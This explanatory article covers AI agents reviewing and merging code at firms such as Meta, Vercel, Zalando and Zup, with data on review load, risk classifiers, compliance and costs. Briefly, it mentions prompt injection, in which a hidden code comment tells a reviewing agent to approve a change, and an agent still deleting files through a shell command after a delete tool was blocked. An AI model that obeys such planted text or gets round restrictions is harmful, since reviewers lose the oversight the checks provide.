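
If the number of pull requests rises by 76%, as it did at Spotify, and reviewers get no extra time, each pull request gets 43% less review time on average. The changes may also be longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the amount of code in each change roughly doubled. With fixed reviewing hours, each line would get about a third as much review time as before. Some large groups at Meta had thousands of changes waiting for review.

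Firms can move people from writing code to reviewing it, and many have. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied hundreds of companies using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering work. It compared firms that had adopted agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the study's November update, which adds five months of data.

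| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (finished pieces of work) | Small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from pull request to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

Finished work rose by much less than code did, but the gap may be narrowing. The August version ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, and the November estimate is above 12%. Better models or the change in the sample of firms could explain the higher estimate.

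According to the November version's estimates, review labour at these firms rose 43.4%, slightly more than the number of pull requests, so reviewers spent about 6% more time per change. Comments per change rose 38.6%, while bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly. The drawbacks were delay and a 22.7% fall in coding labour.

A big firm can't easily clear its review backlog by hiring, because reviewers usually know the code already, as they did in 82.8% of reviews. A company with 3,000 engineers may have only four who understand how its exports format amounts, and a new employee would need months to learn this. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The exact numbers aren't a sound basis for planning, but they show why firms are under pressure to review less.

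### Should people still review code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that firms should stop requiring code review. Review is supposed to find faults, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and Monperrus thinks agents can do all four more cheaply. A person reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full file, the tests, and the history of every function involved. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review, and Monperrus cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews mostly miss deep faults.

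The paper considers it a dead end to have agents write code while a person must approve all of it. Agents produce long, plausible changes with errors that aren't visible when reading the code, so the reviewer approves them because the code looks right and the tests pass. The paper recommends that a second, independent agent review the changes instead, with people stepping in when that agent is unsure or when a change is high-risk, architecturally new or in regulated code.

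Monperrus presents no new data, and the best recent data count against part of the argument. Reviewers are making more comments, but they would be making fewer if approval had become a formality. Woodruff wrote the same week that most teams end up approving by habit, then withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's update. He still has reasonable reservations that firms that pay for Jellyfish may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are not the same as outages.

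Software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) gives a different reason for review in *Agentic Code Review*. Teams used to learn how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes, and nobody had to plan it. Monperrus answers that an agent can write a better explanation at each merge than a busy colleague would. That helps only if people read the explanations. Osmani isn't against AI reviewers and uses agents to sort incoming pull requests, but thinks somebody still has to be confident that a change is right. How much this matters depends on the project, because a solo developer with no users can skip checks that the team behind a ten-year-old application needs.

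An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a fault and the reviewer catches 80% of faults. Then 2% of all changes are faulty and get through. If the reviewer is built on the same model and misses half of the faults entirely, but catches 80% of the rest, the figure rises to 6%. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes using several reviewers based on different models. He also acknowledges that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, where someone hides a comment in the code instructing the reviewing agent to approve it.

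AI review is spreading. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review code (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Atlassian, which sells an AI reviewer, says the tool cut the time pull requests take by 30.8%. At Ramp, a separate model reviews each pull request before a person does.

The two sides agree more than Monperrus's title suggests, because the exceptions cover most of the changes that defenders of review worry about. In practice, they disagree about whether software can reliably identify risky changes.

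### Merging without a reviewer

Vercel, a web-hosting company, has tested this on one of its largest repositories, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* begins with approval by habit. Reviewers had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. (Some of those reviewers will have read a correct change and had nothing to add.)

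Vercel had a language model label every change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security, sign-in or infrastructure count as high risk and still need human review. Any change to at least 100 files also counts as high risk, regardless of the model's label. At first the model only labelled changes, and Vercel spent about three weeks improving its prompt before showing engineers the labels. Low-risk changes merged without review only in the last phase.

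Vercel reversed none of the 671 changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed. This difference could easily be chance, since both reversals would fall in the reviewed group about one time in five even if review had no effect. With no reversals in 671 changes, the true reversal rate for unreviewed changes is probably below 0.6%. But engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and reversal counts miss those repairs.

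The effect on the remaining reviews may matter more. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. However, the one change that caused an incident was a high-risk one that a person had approved.

Meta runs a larger and stricter version, called RADAR. A change written by an agent has to pass several gates:

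1. The instructions the agent followed must have a clean 60-day record, with no production incidents and few reversals or rejections.
2. A machine-learning model scores the change's risk. Only the safest 20% qualify, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
4. The change must pass the usual automatic checks.

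Changes from scripts that always make the same edit can skip the AI review, much as they can at Spotify. By the time the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers reverted the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

Those ratios mostly show that Meta sorts its changes well, because the comparison leaves out the risky ones. In the paper's illustration of the risk model, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. That tenth would have about 13 times the incident rate of the rest even if the same people reviewed everything. Adams and colleagues have therefore shown that RADAR can take over the review of many safe changes without visible harm, but not that it reviews better than people do.

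Some firms stop short of automatic merging. At Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, a bot approves low-risk changes but a person still merges them. Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under five minutes, though Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Other firms accept AI approval because they can undo mistakes quickly. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* explains that the company ships small changes hundreds of times a day, and that merged code is live in 12 minutes on average. Girish Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Meta meant to bring better-qualified reviewers to the riskiest changes.

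On this evidence, a firm can safely drop mandatory review of documentation changes, styling and routine clean-up once it has tested its own classifier. The case for dropping it for changes to payments or access rights is much weaker, because none of these firms has tried it and published the result.

### Old systems and unwritten reasons

Suppose the French export separates columns with commas because one large customer's accounting program accepts nothing else. An engineer agreed to this in a phone call nine years ago and has since left. The agent can read all the code and still not find the reason. If it changes the separator, the tests will pass, but the customer's accounts department won't be able to load its file.

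Agents already struggle with information that is missing, out of date or in the wrong place, such as OpenAI's decisions in Slack or Amazon's old wiki page. People lack context too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey in which only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far a change's effects might reach.

Ramp addresses this by connecting the agent to records the company has kept since its first year. An older firm can't recreate a phone call, but it can write down each lesson when somebody discovers it, as Shopify does in River's skill files. It can also test old behaviour before changing anything. For example, an agent could run last month's real exports through the old and new code and list every difference for a person to judge. This would reveal the changed separator, but not why it mattered.

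Agents may be making code harder to understand. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from a coding agent, and matched them with similar projects that had no such pull requests. It grouped the adopting projects by whether they already showed signs of using an AI-assisted code editor.

| Average change after adoption | Agents were the first AI tool (401 projects) | AI editor came first (117 projects) |
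|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings from code-scanning software | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity, meaning how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow, rose even after the analysis adjusted for project size. Teams already using AI seem to have got the extra complexity without the extra speed, which would be bad for a large firm, where most engineers already use these tools.

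That reading needs some caution because the second group has only 117 projects. The uncertainty around its 3% runs from about −14% to +23%, so a worthwhile gain is still possible. Those projects were also larger, busier and more popular than the others, and a busy project may take longer to absorb changes whatever tools it used before. Complexity in that group was already raised two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of it. Most projects adopted agents between April and July 2025, so the models are well over a year old. Finally, Agarwal and colleagues study volunteers' projects, where nobody has the authority to make everyone tidy up.

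### Zalando: a large firm outside the software industry

Zalando, an online clothing retailer with more than 15,000 employees and over 250 engineering teams, is one of the few large companies outside the software industry to describe its use of coding agents in detail. *Agentic Engineering at Zalando* (Ocytko, 2026) looks back on two and a half years of that use.

Zalando lets teams choose their own tools. Teams reach the models through a central gateway with about 2,000 users a month. A shared collection of skills helps agents with common jobs such as migrations, and another tool runs a coding agent across many repositories at once, according to Port's *Inside Zalando's software factory*.

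At Zalando, a bot scores the risk of every pull request using rules drawn from the company's past incidents. It rates documentation changes as low risk and configuration changes of the kind that once caused an outage as high risk. About a third of pull requests now merge on the bot's approval alone, and Zalando credits this with cutting the time to merge by 20 to 40%. Engineers have begun to split their work so that the low-risk parts can merge quickly. Small changes are easier to check, but several that look harmless could add up to a change that the bot would have stopped.

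Zalando needed legal clearance before it could use a cloud model to find patterns in its older incident reports, because they contain the names of on-call staff and confidential business figures. It chose its models more for compliance than for technical reasons. As of September 2025, the system still identified the wrong cause in about 10% of cases, and people checked a sample of 10 to 20% of its output.

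Zalando also measured complexity in four codebases, one of them over twelve years old. Complexity rose as the company adopted agents and then levelled off, though Ocytko doesn't claim that the problem has gone away.

Zalando does not yet have the kind of agent described in the other case studies, one that takes a request and works on it alone. In August 2026 it was still planning a platform for such agents, along with a service that would give each agent limited credentials and record whose authority it carried. The company has 250 engineering teams and years of experience, and it has automated a good part of its review, but its engineers still mostly run their agents by hand.

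### What the 2026 surveys count

Zalando may be fairly typical, but surveys make it hard to tell. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner gives these results:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation relies on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote | 47% |
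| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges | 82% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivery | 45% |
| Review has become slower since they adopted AI | 38% |
| Review has become faster | 25% |
| Their standards for reviewing AI code are clear and consistently applied | 14% |

The first two rows are consistent if an agent reviews first and a person reviews after it. They suggest that many organisations use agents in daily work but few trust them to work alone. However, the respondents are individuals, and several may work for one employer. Someone who says their organisation "relies on" agents could be describing one enthusiastic team. The results also don't separate large firms from small ones.

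Chen and Stratton instead count firms, and in their November data 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, although people still wrote most of the reviews. Here too, a company with one pilot team could count the same as one that uses the tool everywhere. Both results support the claim that AI is common in software work at established firms. Neither shows how many large firms use unattended agents beyond a pilot, but the share must be well below 79%. Researchers could find out by asking firms how many changes agents made to live systems in the past month without anyone steering them.

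### Who is the author when an agent wrote it?

Many companies have a rule, which auditors call separation of duties, that nobody may approve their own change. It protects against fraud as well as mistakes, since an employee who can both write and release code could quietly send payments to their own account. The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS 4.0, requires firms that review code changes by hand to use a reviewer other than the author.

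Such rules assume that the author is a person. Suppose the support employee asks for the French export fix, an engineer corrects the agent halfway through, and the agent writes all of the code. The firm could name the author in three ways:

| Who counts as the author | Who may approve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Anyone, including the person who asked | One person can request and release a change alone |
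| The person who asked | Anyone else, including the engineer who steered | Somebody may approve their own idea |
| Everyone who steered the agent | Only people who stayed out of the thread | Safest, but there may be nobody qualified left |

The first reading satisfies the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. The second is a workable compromise for ordinary code, and is close to Stripe's practice of having two engineers look at each change. The third is the most faithful to the rule, but it clashes with public channels like Shopify's, where experts are encouraged to join in. If all four engineers who understand exports have commented in the thread, none of them is allowed to approve the result.

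Engineers also seem to favour holding the requester accountable. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and a program merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

Having one agent write a change and another review it doesn't guarantee separation of duties. If one engineer can edit both agents' instructions, that engineer controls the whole change. A firm that relies on AI approval would need someone else to control the reviewing agent's instructions and choice of model.

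Vercel argues that compliance frameworks don't specifically require review by a person, only that changes be authorised, documented, tested and approved through a consistent process. It says it kept its SOC 2 status, which is based on a common audit of how service companies protect data. Its records also improved, because every change now has a written risk assessment, whereas 52% of the old approvals had no comment. PCI DSS partly supports this reading, since its rule about authors applies only to manual reviews. But Vercel's repository is mostly web pages, and another firm's auditor may be stricter about a payment ledger.

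Meta is more careful with financial systems. RADAR doesn't review engineers' changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial controls at listed companies. Monperrus would also keep a named person for regulated code. This is sensible for most firms, but it helps a bank less than a clothes shop because such rules cover a much larger share of the bank's code.

### What a merged change costs

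Published prices for computing look tiny. Vercel pays about 5 cents for each risk assessment, or $51 a week. Ramp's first payment integration written by an agent cost under $15, and Zalando paid under $40 per repository to move applications to a new set of screen components. All of these leave out people's time. With that included,

cost per merged change = (computing + reviewer's time) ÷ merge rate

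where the first two are costs per attempt. Take $10 of computing, half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and a merge rate of 60%. Each merged change costs $100. Halving the price of computing would save about $8, and halving the reviewing time would save about $42. For ordinary work, a firm should worry more about its reviewers than its AI bill. OpenAI's researchers, at a median of $2,400 a day, are the exception.

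Waste can still add up across hundreds of teams. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed and stored, and Zalando expected stored text to make up at least 80% of its engineers' input. For one engineer, it was less than 30%. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, that engineer's input cost about 2.6 times as much as it would have at 80%. Zalando found this, along with spending on titles for terminal windows and summaries of idle sessions, only because it went looking for waste.

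In a large firm, one team often benefits from changes that other teams have to review. A team can send an automated change to 200 others, and its budget will show only a few hundred dollars of computing. If each recipient spends half an hour on review, the company has used 100 hours of staff time that no AI budget records. Charging the sender for reviewers' time would discourage careless requests, though it might also discourage useful maintenance. Most firms couldn't do this yet. In LeadDev's survey, 30% tracked how much AI their staff used, 22% tracked faults that reached customers, and 24% tracked nothing about review.

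### Who looks after an internal agent?

An agent built in-house needs people to maintain it long after the first demonstration. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) gives a frank history of one. Zup, a Brazilian technology company, already sold an AI assistant that could suggest code but not act on it. In early 2024, adding an agent would have meant changes throughout that product, and its schedule had no room for them, so two developers built one separately as a side project. It became CodeGen, which Zup's developers now use every day.

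The two first tried LangChain, a popular framework for building on language models. It was designed for steps that run in one direction, but an agent has to work in a loop, so they wrote the loop themselves. Frameworks later added a similar design, and the team is now moving to one of them. Pinto and colleagues see this as a success, because writing their own loop taught them what to look for in a framework. It also means Zup is replacing the core of its agent about two years after writing it.

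The team found that clearer tool descriptions and error messages improved the agent more than better prompts did. As part of the upkeep, the team reads the logs to find tools that the agent keeps misusing. It also found that blocking the agent from deleting files didn't work while the agent could still type a delete command, so each new tool requires rechecking the existing restrictions. Developers start by approving each edit and command, and most gradually let the agent work alone. The paper gives no counts of users, accepted changes or accidents, so these lessons come from experience rather than measurement.

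It is risky for a whole company to depend on a side project. If Zup's two developers had left in the first year, nobody else would have known why the loop worked as it did. At Ramp, four engineers, a director and a part-time product manager own Inspect, and more than 150 other engineers have contributed to it. InfoQ notes that smaller companies may lack the skills or money for this, and they can buy an agent instead.

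Large firms have an advantage because they spread the cost of a team over more engineers. A team of five that costs $1.25 million a year comes to $5,000 per engineer in a company with 250 engineers, and $250 per engineer in a company with 5,000.
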